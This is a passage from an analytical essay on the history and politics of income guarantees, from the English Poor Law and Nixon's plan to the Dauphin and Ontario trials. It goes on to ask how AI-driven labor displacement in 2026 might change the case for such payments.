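A later reform is better evidence that voting rules mattered. In 1894 Parliament gave each voter a single vote, introduced a secret ballot and removed the magistrates' automatic seats. Chapman studied 225 rural unions between 1885 and 1905 and found that spending rose after the reform, with larger increases in more unequal districts. Chapman had no direct data on wealth and estimated inequality from the share of a district's servants who worked for the top 5% of households. Recipients had not taken over the system, since few poor people joined the new boards and most members were farmers. A general softening of attitudes in the 1890s would not by itself explain why spending rose more in unequal districts.

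### Protest in the textile towns

The commissioners introduced the new system quickly in the rural south, where landowners had asked for it. They reached the north in 1837, just as a depression put many textile workers out of work. No workhouse could hold most of a town, and threatening people with the workhouse could not get them into work because there were no jobs.

The protest united Tories who disliked control from London with radicals who called the workhouses "Bastilles". The Victorian Web reports that troops had to protect guardians in Bradford from rioters, and that those in Huddersfield defied the law for more than a year. Some protesters stood for election as guardians to obstruct the Act. They also spread stories of cruelty in southern workhouses, some true and some invented.

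Todmorden, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire, refused to pay poor rates to its new union. Calderdale Council describes boycotts of shopkeepers who supported the law. In November 1838 two constables came to seize goods from William Ingham, a local overseer who had refused to pay a fine, and a crowd attacked them.

These protesters were defending a system that spent little on them. But in a slump almost anyone in a textile town might need relief, so people with jobs also had a reason to defend it. Block and Somers criticize Marx and Engels for dismissing poor relief as a feudal remnant without asking why industrial workers cared about it so much.

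Ratepayers also had a reason to resist workhouses, because keeping people in them cost more than paying them at home. Many northern guardians continued to pay people at home, and most of the region's workhouses date from the 1850s and 1860s.

According to Boyer, much of the working class before 1870 considered relief an entitlement, though they rejected the workhouse. In the 1870s Poor Law unions across the country restricted payments to people outside the workhouse, and the number receiving them fell by a third in five years. By the end of the century most workers regarded relief as shameful. The timing suggests that harsh rules helped create the stigma, although better wages may also have made relief seem less normal.

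### Deaths among young children

The cuts to poor relief after 1834 seem to have killed children. Green, Mesevage and colleagues found in *The New Poor Law and the health of the population of England* that a 10% fall in relief spending in rural districts went with about 1.5% to 2% more deaths in early childhood. Given the size of the cuts, they estimate that deaths at ages one to four rose by 8–10% and that rural life expectancy at birth fell by 2–4%. The research used mortality records and old questionnaires and covered more than 7,700 parishes, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025).

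Civil registration of deaths began only in 1837, so official records can't show whether deaths rose after the Act. The 8–10% figure is calculated from the link between spending and mortality, and it is right only if lower spending caused the extra deaths. Poverty might explain the link instead, if poor places had both weak finances and sick children. But the ages affected fit the likely mechanism, which is hunger. The reform removed allowances for large families, especially in counties that had used Speenhamland-style scales, and hunger makes young children more vulnerable to disease.

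*The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*, a popular article by Szreter, Mooney and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that deaths under age ten rose by 12.5% in 307 unions, or 19,000 extra child deaths a year. The 19,000 figure is hard to believe. A 12.5% rise produces that many only if about 150,000 children under ten were already dying in those unions each year. All of England and Wales recorded roughly 350,000 deaths a year at all ages around 1840, and these unions held no more than about 30% of the population. The 19,000 might be a total for several years. The estimate for ages one to four does not depend on this figure.

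The cuts also seem to have increased crime. *Welfare Cuts and Crime* (Melander and Miotto, 2022) compared counties where the reform reduced spending by different amounts and found that larger cuts led to more crime, mainly non-violent property crime.

None of this weakened support for the Act at the time, because nobody measured the deaths. Ratepayers could see their tax bills fall, while the main harm fell on families with little or no say in choosing the guardians.

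### The Family Assistance Plan

In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed replacing Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main American welfare program, with an income guarantee. His Family Assistance Plan would have covered two-parent families on low wages as well as single mothers without jobs (Nixon Library 2023). Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the adviser who led the work, hoped that including working people would free the program from welfare's bad reputation.

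The guarantee was low. Jacobin's *When Richard Nixon Met Karl Polanyi* (2013) puts it at $1,600 a year plus $800 in food stamps for a family of four, when the official poverty line was about $3,700. A family's first $720 of annual earnings would not have reduced the cash payment, and each dollar above that would have reduced it by 50 cents, so the payment would have stopped at earnings of $3,920.

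In mid-April 1969 another White House aide, Martin Anderson, wrote a memo titled "A Short History of a 'Family Security System'". It consisted mostly of excerpts about Speenhamland from Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*. According to Block and Somers, Anderson's point was that guaranteeing poor families a minimum income had ended up limiting what they earned, and that Moynihan's plan might do the same. The memo led Nixon to ask Moynihan whether Polanyi's history was accurate, and Moynihan's staff looked into what historians thought.

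The memo relied on an account that Blaug had challenged six years earlier. That account was also a poor guide to Nixon's plan, which let working families keep half of most of their earnings, while the bread scale usually reduced aid by the full amount earned. Polanyi had also blamed the fall in wages partly on a ban on unions that no longer existed in either country.

The Correspondent's *The bizarre tale of President Nixon and his basic income bill* claims that the memo completely changed Nixon's mind. That can't be right as it stands, because Nixon announced the plan in August 1969, about four months after Anderson wrote the memo, and his administration then spent three years trying to get the plan through Congress. The memo may still have made Nixon more cautious.

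The House of Representatives passed the plan in 1970, but the Senate Finance Committee then rejected it by 10 votes to 6. *The Politics of Guaranteed Income* (2020), which reproduces a review of Moynihan's book about the episode, names four liberals and populists who voted with the conservatives: Fred Harris, Eugene McCarthy, Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson. If those four had voted for the plan, the committee would have approved it by 10 votes to 6.

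Part of the opposition was to the size of the payment. *Guaranteed Income* (2020), a law review article, records complaints that it was too low. A national campaign of welfare recipients demanded $5,500 for a family of four, more than three times the $1,600 in cash on offer. Many northern states already paid single mothers more than $1,600, so those mothers had little to gain. Low-wage employers in the South worried instead that the payment would be high enough to let workers refuse their jobs.

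The taper also caused trouble. Senator John Williams of Delaware showed that a family could end up worse off after earning more, because it might lose food stamps, subsidized housing and medical care along with part of its cash payment. If one program has a 50% taper, a family that receives several benefits can face a much higher combined rate.

The administration spent the next two years moving the plan to the right, which lost it support on the left. A last attempt by Senator Abraham Ribicoff failed in the fall of 1972, and Nixon dropped the plan in 1974, according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*.

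The 1972 bill from which Congress removed the plan for families did create another income guarantee, Supplemental Security Income, which set a national minimum income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. Three years later Congress created the EITC for parents with jobs, and both programs still exist.

Speenhamland remained part of the American welfare debate. Anderson quoted Polanyi at length in *Welfare*, a book attacking both AFDC and income guarantees, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb compared AFDC with the Old Poor Law. Block and Somers think the comparison with England appreciably influenced Congress's decision in 1996 to end poor families' entitlement to assistance. The comparison clearly gave critics a respectable precedent, but AFDC was already unpopular with many people who had never heard of Speenhamland.

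### Divorce in Seattle and Denver

In the late 1970s, opponents of income guarantees gained a new argument. The sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld, who worked on the Seattle and Denver experiments, reported that Black and white couples who received payments broke up roughly 50 percent more often than couples in the comparison group.

Hannan and his colleagues found that the least generous plans seemed to raise separations the most, while the most generous plans had little or no effect. They suggested that a guarantee has two opposing effects. It makes it easier for a wife to leave, because she will have an income of her own, but it also relieves the money troubles that break up marriages, and a larger payment relieves them more. To explain why a small guarantee mattered when a woman who left could already claim welfare, they also had to assume that she would find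 the experiment's money less shameful and easier to get than welfare.

Moynihan, by then a senator, held hearings on the experiments in 1978 and said publicly that he had been wrong about a guaranteed income. This was damaging because he had been the main designer of Nixon's plan. The experiments' findings hurt later attempts at reform, including President Carter's, but they can't explain the defeat of Nixon's plan, which had failed six years before the hearings.

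In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalyzed the data and found that the payments had no effect on the rate of break-ups. They objected that the original analysis had mixed couples who only received cash with couples who were also offered job counseling and training. It had also mixed parents with childless couples, although most proposals for a guarantee concerned families with children. Hannan and Tuma replied in the same journal and stood by their result.

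The dispute was never clearly resolved, and by 1990 few politicians were interested in either side's conclusion. An effect that depends this much on which couples the researchers include is weak grounds for rejecting a national policy, but the reanalysis does not prove that payments never lead couples to separate.

A separation is also not always a loss, although in the 1978 debate a wife leaving a violent husband would have counted as a failure. Calnitsky and Gonalons-Pons compared crime in Dauphin and similar-sized prairie towns and found that both violent crime and total crime fell in Dauphin during Mincome. They suggest that violence between partners may have fallen because families had less financial stress and because a person with an independent income can leave. The police figures they used can't confirm this, and Dauphin is only one town.

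### Stigma in Dauphin

Hannan and his colleagues assumed that people found experimental payments less shameful than welfare. Calnitsky tested this in *More Normal than Welfare* (2016), using surveys from August 1976. In Dauphin, 407 adults responded, about 65% of those enrolled in Mincome at the time. Calnitsky compared them with 40 welfare recipients and with 98 people from other small Manitoba towns who received neither payment but had incomes in the range Mincome covered.

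| Answer | Mincome participants | Welfare recipients | People receiving neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join welfare if it raised their income | 6% | not applicable | 5% |
| Would join Mincome | not applicable | 70% | 42% |
| Never felt embarrassed around people outside the program | 92% | 65% | not applicable |
| Never had difficulties in the community because of the program | 98% | 72% | not applicable |
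| Had some difficulty over credit | 8% | 18% | 12% |

Many participants shared their neighbors' low opinion of welfare. One man wrote that "Welfare to me was accepting something for nothing", but joined Mincome because it "would be a benefit to me at some time". Another said he would suffer before going on welfare, but joined Mincome because he needed extra money.

Of the 322 people who explained why they had joined, 143 said they needed the money or assistance. Another 39 wanted to help with the research, 25 said someone had asked them, and 15 were curious. Calnitsky found no such casual answers among welfare recipients, who had usually applied out of desperation.

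He attributes the difference partly to the rules. Mincome used one formula for low-paid workers, unemployed people and former welfare recipients, so joining did not place anyone in a special category. Participants reported their income by mail each month and got a check in return. Welfare caseworkers could make unexpected home visits and had wide discretion over payments. One welfare recipient complained of "practically having to beg" for extra expenses. A Mincome participant who had also dealt with welfare liked being "left alone".

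How a program was presented also affected its support. Government letters and the local newspaper described Mincome as a scientific test of a policy that might help all Canadians, so participants could tell themselves and others that they were contributing to research. One called taking part "my duty to Canada".

A permanent program would probably not be as free of stigma. People who would have been ashamed to take the money had probably not signed up, and about a third of enrolled adults did not complete the survey. Only about a fifth of residents ever received payments. Among the outsiders, who had not selected themselves by signing up, only 42% were willing to join Mincome, though that was eight times the share willing to join welfare.

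The welfare group was also small, and more than half of its households were headed by single parents, compared with 16% in Dauphin. To account for this difference, Calnitsky looked separately at Mincome participants who had recently been on welfare. Most of the results held for them, though some results about hiding participation from friends, coworkers and shops were weaker.

A national program could copy the mailed checks and the single formula, but it could not keep telling people that they were helping with an experiment. The survey can't show how much of the good feeling depended on being told this.

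The larger limitation is that Calnitsky studied how it felt to receive the money. Federal and provincial taxpayers outside Dauphin paid for nearly all of it, and nobody asked the town to vote for a tax increase. Recipients can feel little stigma even when the people who pay strongly oppose a program.

### How two Canadian experiments ended

Mincome stopped paying families in December 1977 because its three years were over. There was no revolt against it in Dauphin, and the *Dauphin Herald* published only one openly negative report about it, in 1978, after it had closed. Some participants were sorry to see it go, including a woman who did not want to return to "that same lousy welfare".

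It is harder to explain why no permanent program followed. According to Calnitsky, the guaranteed income was widely discussed in Canadian policy debates between 1968 and 1973. By 1977, high inflation and unemployment had made a large new program look expensive. Premier Schreyer, who had called a guaranteed income "necessary and inevitable", lost Manitoba's October 1977 election to a more conservative party. There was also no final report, so supporters had no results to cite.

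Ontario ended its pilot early. In 2017 the province's Liberal government began enrolling about 4,000 people on low incomes in and around Hamilton, Thunder Bay and Lindsay. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, less half of any earnings, for three years. The Progressive Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would let the pilot finish. They won, cancelled it at the end of July, and stopped the payments in March 2019.

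The new government ended the pilot before researchers could measure whether people were working less, so the results had nothing to do with the decision. The minister responsible called the pilot expensive and unsustainable, but a three-year trial has a fixed cost. The government objected to the policy itself, and ending the pilot lost it few votes because only about 4,000 people lost a payment, in a province of some 14 million.

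### Voters and legislators

In a June 2016 referendum, more than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, recalls the campaign's giant poster in Geneva, which read, "What would you do if your income were taken care of?" The proposal would have covered everyone, so nobody could call it a handout to an undeserving minority.

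The Swiss constitutional text left the amount and the funding to later legislation. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, and the government opposed the idea, warning of higher taxes and damage to the economy. Voters therefore had to weigh an uncertain payment against a tax increase that was also uncertain but probably large. The vote is strong evidence that universality alone does not win support. It is weaker evidence of how people would vote on a smaller payment with a clear source of funding, or in a country with high unemployment, which Switzerland did not have.

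Local guaranteed income programs in the United States have been small, but Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws in 2023 and 2024 banning cities and counties from running them. In Texas, the state supreme court blocked a plan by Harris County, which includes Houston, to pay about 1,900 poor households $500 a month for 18 months. The county was going to use federal pandemic aid, so the plan required no new local tax. Opponents of these programs objected mainly to giving people money without requiring work.

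Americans are more evenly divided than Swiss voters were. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of adults favored a government payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen and 54% opposed it. About two-thirds of people under 30 favored it.

In a poll published in 2018, Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans whether they supported a basic income as a way to help workers who lose their jobs because of AI, and 48% did. About 80% of those supporters thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

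Both polls were taken before the current generation of AI, when most people were unlikely to lose a job to a program. Nicholson (2026) reports that polls still show most people would rather work. That is believable, but it does not mean they would oppose the payments. People can prefer a job and still want a benefit if the job disappears, as many of Dauphin's participants did.

### Testing the three explanations

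Broad eligibility explains the protest in the textile towns fairly well, because people who had jobs in a good year could expect to need relief in a bad one. Narrow eligibility helps explain why governments could so easily let Mincome lapse and cancel Ontario's pilot, since hardly any voters had received the money. But this explanation fails badly in Switzerland, where voters rejected a universal basic income. A ten-country study by the sociologist Lane Kenworthy, cited by Calnitsky, found that universal programs were no more robust than targeted ones. The EITC has grown for decades even though it excludes everyone without earnings.

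Views about who deserves help best explain what the US Congress did in the 1970s. It rejected a guarantee for families with working-age parents, accepted one for people not expected to work, and supplemented the wages of working parents. These views also fit the American state bans, since the programs cost local taxpayers too little for expense to be a likely reason. They fit England after 1834 less well. The reformers wrote mainly about idle able-bodied men, but Chapman notes that the new boards reduced support for every group, including the sick, the old and children. Evidence from Dauphin also suggests that a program's rules can change who seems deserving, because participants who looked down on welfare recipients did not see themselves as the same kind of recipient.

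Cost explains the English case better. Landowners who believed relief was reducing their rents gained control of it and cut it, and spending rose again after they lost their extra votes. The Swiss result and the Gallup poll also fit, since people seem to like a basic income much less when they expect to pay for it. Cost can't explain Congress's choices in 1972, because the guarantee for old and disabled people needed tax money too. Alaska's dividend is nearly universal and requires no tax on residents, so its long survival can't show which matters more.

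## What changes if AI lowers the demand for labor

The programs in this history all ran in economies that still needed most people's work, even where one trade or county did not. AI could change that. By late 2026, it had probably made first jobs harder for some young people to get, but it had not caused mass unemployment.

### The American job market in late 2026

Most of the detailed evidence is American. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Yet employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low with very little job growth because the workforce is aging and immigration has slowed. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year, less than inflation.

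Employers are hiring slowly but laying off few people. In September they laid off 1.6 million, about 1% of their employees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

Only a small part of those layoffs seems to involve AI, even by employers' own account. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that companies announce, and its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 from January to November, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Companies attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same data. The cuts attributed to AI over those 11 months equal less than a tenth of all layoffs in September alone, but they are up 160% from the same months of 2025. Insurers and makers of consumer goods, as well as technology companies, now cite AI, according to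 *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

An employer's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence, though, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Some announced cuts may also never happen. For example, Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs until 2030. Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired.

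Researchers find the clearest effect among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026 to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in most occupations with those in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Employment in the exposed group fell about 11% after November 2022, while it grew about 10% in the other group. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap comes mainly from fewer hires, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

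Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% gap as the effect of AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the paper flawed. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or control for exposure to higher interest rates, so neither the technology sector nor interest rates can fully explain it.

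Economists at three regional Federal Reserve banks also see a hiring problem, but they disagree about whom it affects. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations because people who lose a job take longer to find another. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) reports a similar slowdown. In January, however, the Dallas Fed traced the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many graduates do.

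Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after adding those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both results can be right, because a graduate who trained as a programmer but works in a shop earns less without being unemployed.

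The evidence on wages is even less settled. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) find that real wage growth fell after 2023 in occupations heavily exposed to AI, especially for the lowest paid, but they find no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse.

AI's effect on employment across the whole economy is hard to separate from other causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, but the researchers who made the estimate say high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Productivity has grown much faster since 2022 in the three industries that use AI most (Wilkins, 2026, *There Are Now Growing Signs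 That AI Is Hurting Employment*), which could mean they are producing the same output with fewer staff. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, 2026, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*).

### Whether new work will replace the old

Past experience supports economists who expect employment to hold up. When machines took over old tasks, people moved to new ones, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during a transition, with the losses speeding up in economic slowdowns. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that as AI takes over a task, people will do more work checking and supervising what it produces. Lichtenberg reports that even Amodei, who predicted in 2025 that AI could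 eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, has since suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone may end up doing the other 10%.

The historical pattern may not continue, because each earlier machine could do only a few things. A woman who lost her work to a spinning machine was still better than any machine at nearly everything else. If AI can learn a new task as cheaply as a person can, new tasks won't necessarily create jobs for people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by David Autor and colleagues showing that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace.

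So far, the American figures seem to show partial displacement. A government planning an income guarantee has to consider both partial displacement and a future in which AI does most paid work, and the historical findings apply very differently to the two cases.

### When working less costs little

In Mincome and later trials, a fall in working hours counted as a cost because employers wanted the work done. When people worked less, employers lost output and governments lost tax revenue. A payment can't cause these losses if the recipient has no job to leave.

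While displacement is partial, it matters which jobs people leave. Little is lost if a guarantee leads a 60-year-old office worker to retire early and the employer gives the work to AI or to a graduate who would otherwise have had no job. But if a nurse retires early and AI can't do the nursing, patients get less care. A guarantee generous enough for displaced office workers would also be open to nurses, so its taper would still affect how much useful work people did.

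A low taper can't create jobs. Employment hardly changed in the first year of the Finnish experiment, perhaps because many recipients could not get jobs, even though working had become more rewarding. If AI did nearly all paid work, the taper would have almost no effect on how much people worked. It would still determine how much the government paid to the few people who had earnings.

The EITC depends even more on the supply of jobs, because a family would lose it once none of its members had a job. It helps someone who moves from an office job to a lower-paid one, but not someone who can't find work.

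### Refusing a job that AI can do

Wages rose in Dauphin and in the Kenyan villages when people received an income without having to work for it. Employers raise wages in this situation only if they would rather pay more than leave the work undone, and AI gives them another option. If AI can do a job for 60 a day, a worker who earns 50 might use a guaranteed income to bargain for 60, but one who holds out for 70 will lose the job to AI. The highest wage a worker can bargain for falls as AI gets cheaper.

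Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, concludes that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown quote him arguing that workers can demand better pay when they are likely to have several job offers. A government check does not provide those offers. This objection is strongest for small payments, because a person with enough to live on can at least turn down a bad job, even if nobody offers a better one.

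Employers would also keep less of a wage supplement if AI could easily replace people, because labor demand would then respond more strongly to wages. In the earlier example, employers kept a third of the supplement. If demand responded ten times as strongly, they would keep less than 5%.

The larger problem would be cost. If AI can do a job for 30% of what a worker needs to live on, the government has to pay the other 70% to keep that person employed, and more whenever AI gets cheaper. Hand-loom weavers faced similar competition from the power loom, but relief in their districts was far too small to make up the difference.

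### Growing industries elsewhere

English parishes supported people who had lost their work while industry was growing elsewhere in the country. Riots over threshing machines were less common near manufacturing towns, probably because men there could leave for other jobs. For an American office worker today, the equivalent of those jobs is mostly work in another occupation. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

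As long as other occupations are growing, a guarantee can pay for people to move into them or give people a reason to put off moving, as winter relief may have done in southern England. Payments that last a few years might then be enough. If AI could do most of the work in most occupations, people would have nowhere to move to, and a time limit would only end their payments.

Relief could be easier to fund under general automation than after the loss of a single trade. When a parish lost its spinning work, it lost income as well as jobs, so relief became harder to afford just as more people needed it. AI that replaced most workers would presumably raise total production, and a national government could afford much larger payments if it could tax the gains. A country that bought its AI from abroad might not be able to tax them, which would leave it in a position closer to the parish's.

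### Why firms might automate too much

The payments could also affect how many jobs firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the industry loses sales.

Suppose seven firms compete in an industry. A worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so automating a job saves 70. The displaced worker gets back 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so is 70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated the job loses only 5.

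Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job costs more to convert. In this example the conversion cost is 1 for a job at the 1% mark, 50 at the halfway mark and 100 for the last job. Each firm continues until that cost reaches 65, which is the saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 5. It therefore automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. In general:

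share each firm automates = (saving − lost sales / number of firms) / k

best share for the firms together = (saving − lost sales) / k

Here k is the conversion cost of the last job, 100 in the example. Both shares have to lie between 0 and 1.

A firm that stopped at 35% alone would still lose sales as workers laid off by its rivals spent less, and it would give up savings that the rivals kept. Automating 65% is best for each firm whatever the others do, so firms would have no reason to keep a promise to automate less unless somebody could enforce it. By the model's formulas, if all firms stopped at 35%, profits would be about 6 higher for each original job than with no automation, and workers' total income would fall by 24.5%. When firms compete and automate 65%, the profit gain is less than 2 and workers' total income falls by 45.5%.

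A UBI doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because people get it whether or not they have a job. A layoff still leaves the worker 70 worse off and costs the industry 35 in sales. The UBI raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A payment that goes only to displaced workers can change the decision, because it replaces part of the income lost in the layoff. The table applies the model's formulas to several policies, assuming the public money comes from outside the industry.

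| Policy | Jobs each firm automates | Best share for the firms together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| UBI | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Public payments that raise the share of lost pay recovered from 30% to 80% | 69% | 60% | 9 points |
| Severance of 20 per job, paid by the firm | 46% | 25% | 21 points |
| Tax of 30 on each automated job | 35% | 35% | None |

Public payments to displaced workers make layoffs less harmful, but firms automate slightly more because the people they lay off keep buying. English farmers had a similar incentive to lay off threshers when their neighbours paid most of the cost of supporting them. Firms automate less if they pay the displaced workers themselves. Only the tax closes the gap completely, because it charges each firm for the sales that the other six lose.

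Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution against applying their result to every UBI, and the design matters. Under a negative income tax with a 50% taper, a low-paid worker who loses 100 in earnings gets 50 more from the government, so it works like the payment to displaced workers. A UBI funded by a tax on earnings would have much the same effect, because a laid-off worker stops paying the tax, provided the government replaces the lost revenue from another source.

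For the model's result to hold, displaced workers must recover less than their old pay, and owners must spend less of their income on the industry's products than workers do. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas defend the first assumption with studies of earlier layoffs, which found large and lasting losses of earnings. The basic version also holds wages and output fixed, but they report that the gap remains when they relax both assumptions.

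Two omissions seem more serious. A central bank or government would normally respond to a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates or spending more itself, but the model includes no such response. The basic version also assumes that the industry produces the same quantity of goods however much it automates, so lost spending appears as lower prices. Customers then get the same goods for less money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only the lost revenue and wages. Their argument that firms ignore part of the harm they cause is sound, but their conclusion that automation leaves both workers and owners worse off than they would be if firms automated less is less secure, and nobody has tested it against data.

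### What jobs supply besides money

Even a guarantee that replaced all of a person's lost pay might not make up for losing the job. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on several groups of people who don't do ordinary paid work, of whom unemployed people are the most like displaced workers. Losing a job involuntarily lowers life satisfaction, harms mental and physical health and raises mortality. Lost income explains only part of this harm, and the harm grows the longer unemployment lasts. Unemployed people's day-to-day mood often holds up better than their life satisfaction, perhaps because many people don't enjoy their working hours much.

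Retired people also have no job, but they are generally satisfied with their lives if they chose to stop working. They face some risk of cognitive decline and may lose some sense of purpose, but volunteering and similar activities reduce both problems. Unemployed people's well-being can rise when they reach retirement age and are no longer expected to work, even if their income and daily routine stay the same.

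Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins, so jobs must offer them something besides pay. Gulf governments have supported their citizens with secure public jobs, and in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce. Well-being there can be high, but Chan and colleagues warn that people come to depend on the state and may refuse private jobs that pay less.

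Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, conclude that purely material measures such as a UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". The evidence supports this for people who lose their jobs while most of their neighbors keep theirs. It is less clear what would happen if most people stopped working. The finding about retirement age suggests that much of the harm comes from failing to do what others expect. That expectation might fade, but it could take a long time. In one American poll, 67% of respondents thought people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

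Payment rules can affect how recipients see themselves. Mincome's participants, for example, distinguished their checks from welfare. But rules can't provide company, structure or the sense of being useful. OpenResearch's recipients reported higher well-being only in the first year, and most of them could still get a job if they wanted one.

### Whether people could defend their payments

An income guarantee that replaced most wages would leave people dependent on whoever controlled it. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people whose labor is not needed would struggle to defend such payments. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Citizens could also strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue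 and runs the security forces, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

People could gradually lose most of their influence over companies and public agencies without anyone planning it, if each organization handed decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better. Kulveit and co-authors doubt that elections would be enough protection, because AI could also come to shape what voters read and how governments carry out decisions.

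English history gives this argument mixed support. Farmers tolerated winter relief partly because they needed the same men at harvest. But in 1834 Parliament cut relief for labourers, who had no vote, even though they were still essential at harvest. Spending rose after the voting reform of 1894, although employers needed the poor no more than before. In both cases, political rights seem to have mattered more than the demand for the recipients' work.

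People who expect votes and institutions to be enough can also point to Supplemental Security Income, which has survived since 1972 even though it goes to old and disabled people whose labor employers mostly do not need. Another common example is Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil began to provide much of its revenue. If Narayanan is right that people will supervise AI for a long time, employers will still need them, and citizens will keep some of their leverage.

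The Gulf states show that governments sometimes provide generously for citizens whose work supplies little of the revenue, but in most of these states citizens can't vote out the rulers who set the terms. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem for spouses who depend on a partner's income. Many are content, but dependence can make it harder to leave a bad relationship, and they are vulnerable if the support ends.

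None of these examples fully tests the argument. Pensioners are a minority, most workers expect to become pensioners, and Norway still needs most of its people to work and pay taxes. No democracy has yet supported a majority whose labor it did not need. Voting rights may depend on governments needing their citizens, since many governments extended the vote while they relied on mass armies and large industrial workforces. If so, people would have the most power to secure a guarantee, and legal protection for it, while most of them still have jobs.

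## What current proposals would pay, to whom, and from what

As of December 2026, Congress had adopted none of the main American proposals for supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. The most detailed ones come from AI companies, or from politicians who want to take some of those companies' shares. Some would pay a temporary wage supplement to people who have taken a worse job, and others would pay everyone for life.

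### Amodei's steps

Amodei wants governments to slow job losses first. They would give employers tax incentives not to lay people off, and top up the pay of displaced workers who had to take a lower-paid job. They would provide long-term income support, perhaps a UBI, only if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. The money would come from taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

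The policy framework that accompanied his essay (Anthropic, 2026) ties these steps to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would pay the wage supplement, reward employers that retain staff, and give more Americans an investment account, which could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10%, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. People who had used them up would get a monthly payment, as would new entrants to the workforce who could show they had looked for work and not found it. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, benefits would stop tracking people's old wages and move toward a common floor, which would make them an income guarantee. Anthropic lists a UBI and public investment funds as candidates for that stage but does not yet recommend either.

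The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger for payments, because it misses graduates who settle for lower-paid work and people who stop looking. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, labor force participation and labor's share of national income, but it doesn't set the levels at which payments would start.

The employer tax credits, like the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, would be partly a windfall, because some firms would have kept their workers anyway. Anthropic would limit the credits to firms that move people into substantially different roles, and accepts that the credits could still attract fraud or keep unproductive firms going. Amodei thinks governments should tolerate such problems because productivity gains from AI would probably make up for them.

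### Wage insurance for displaced workers

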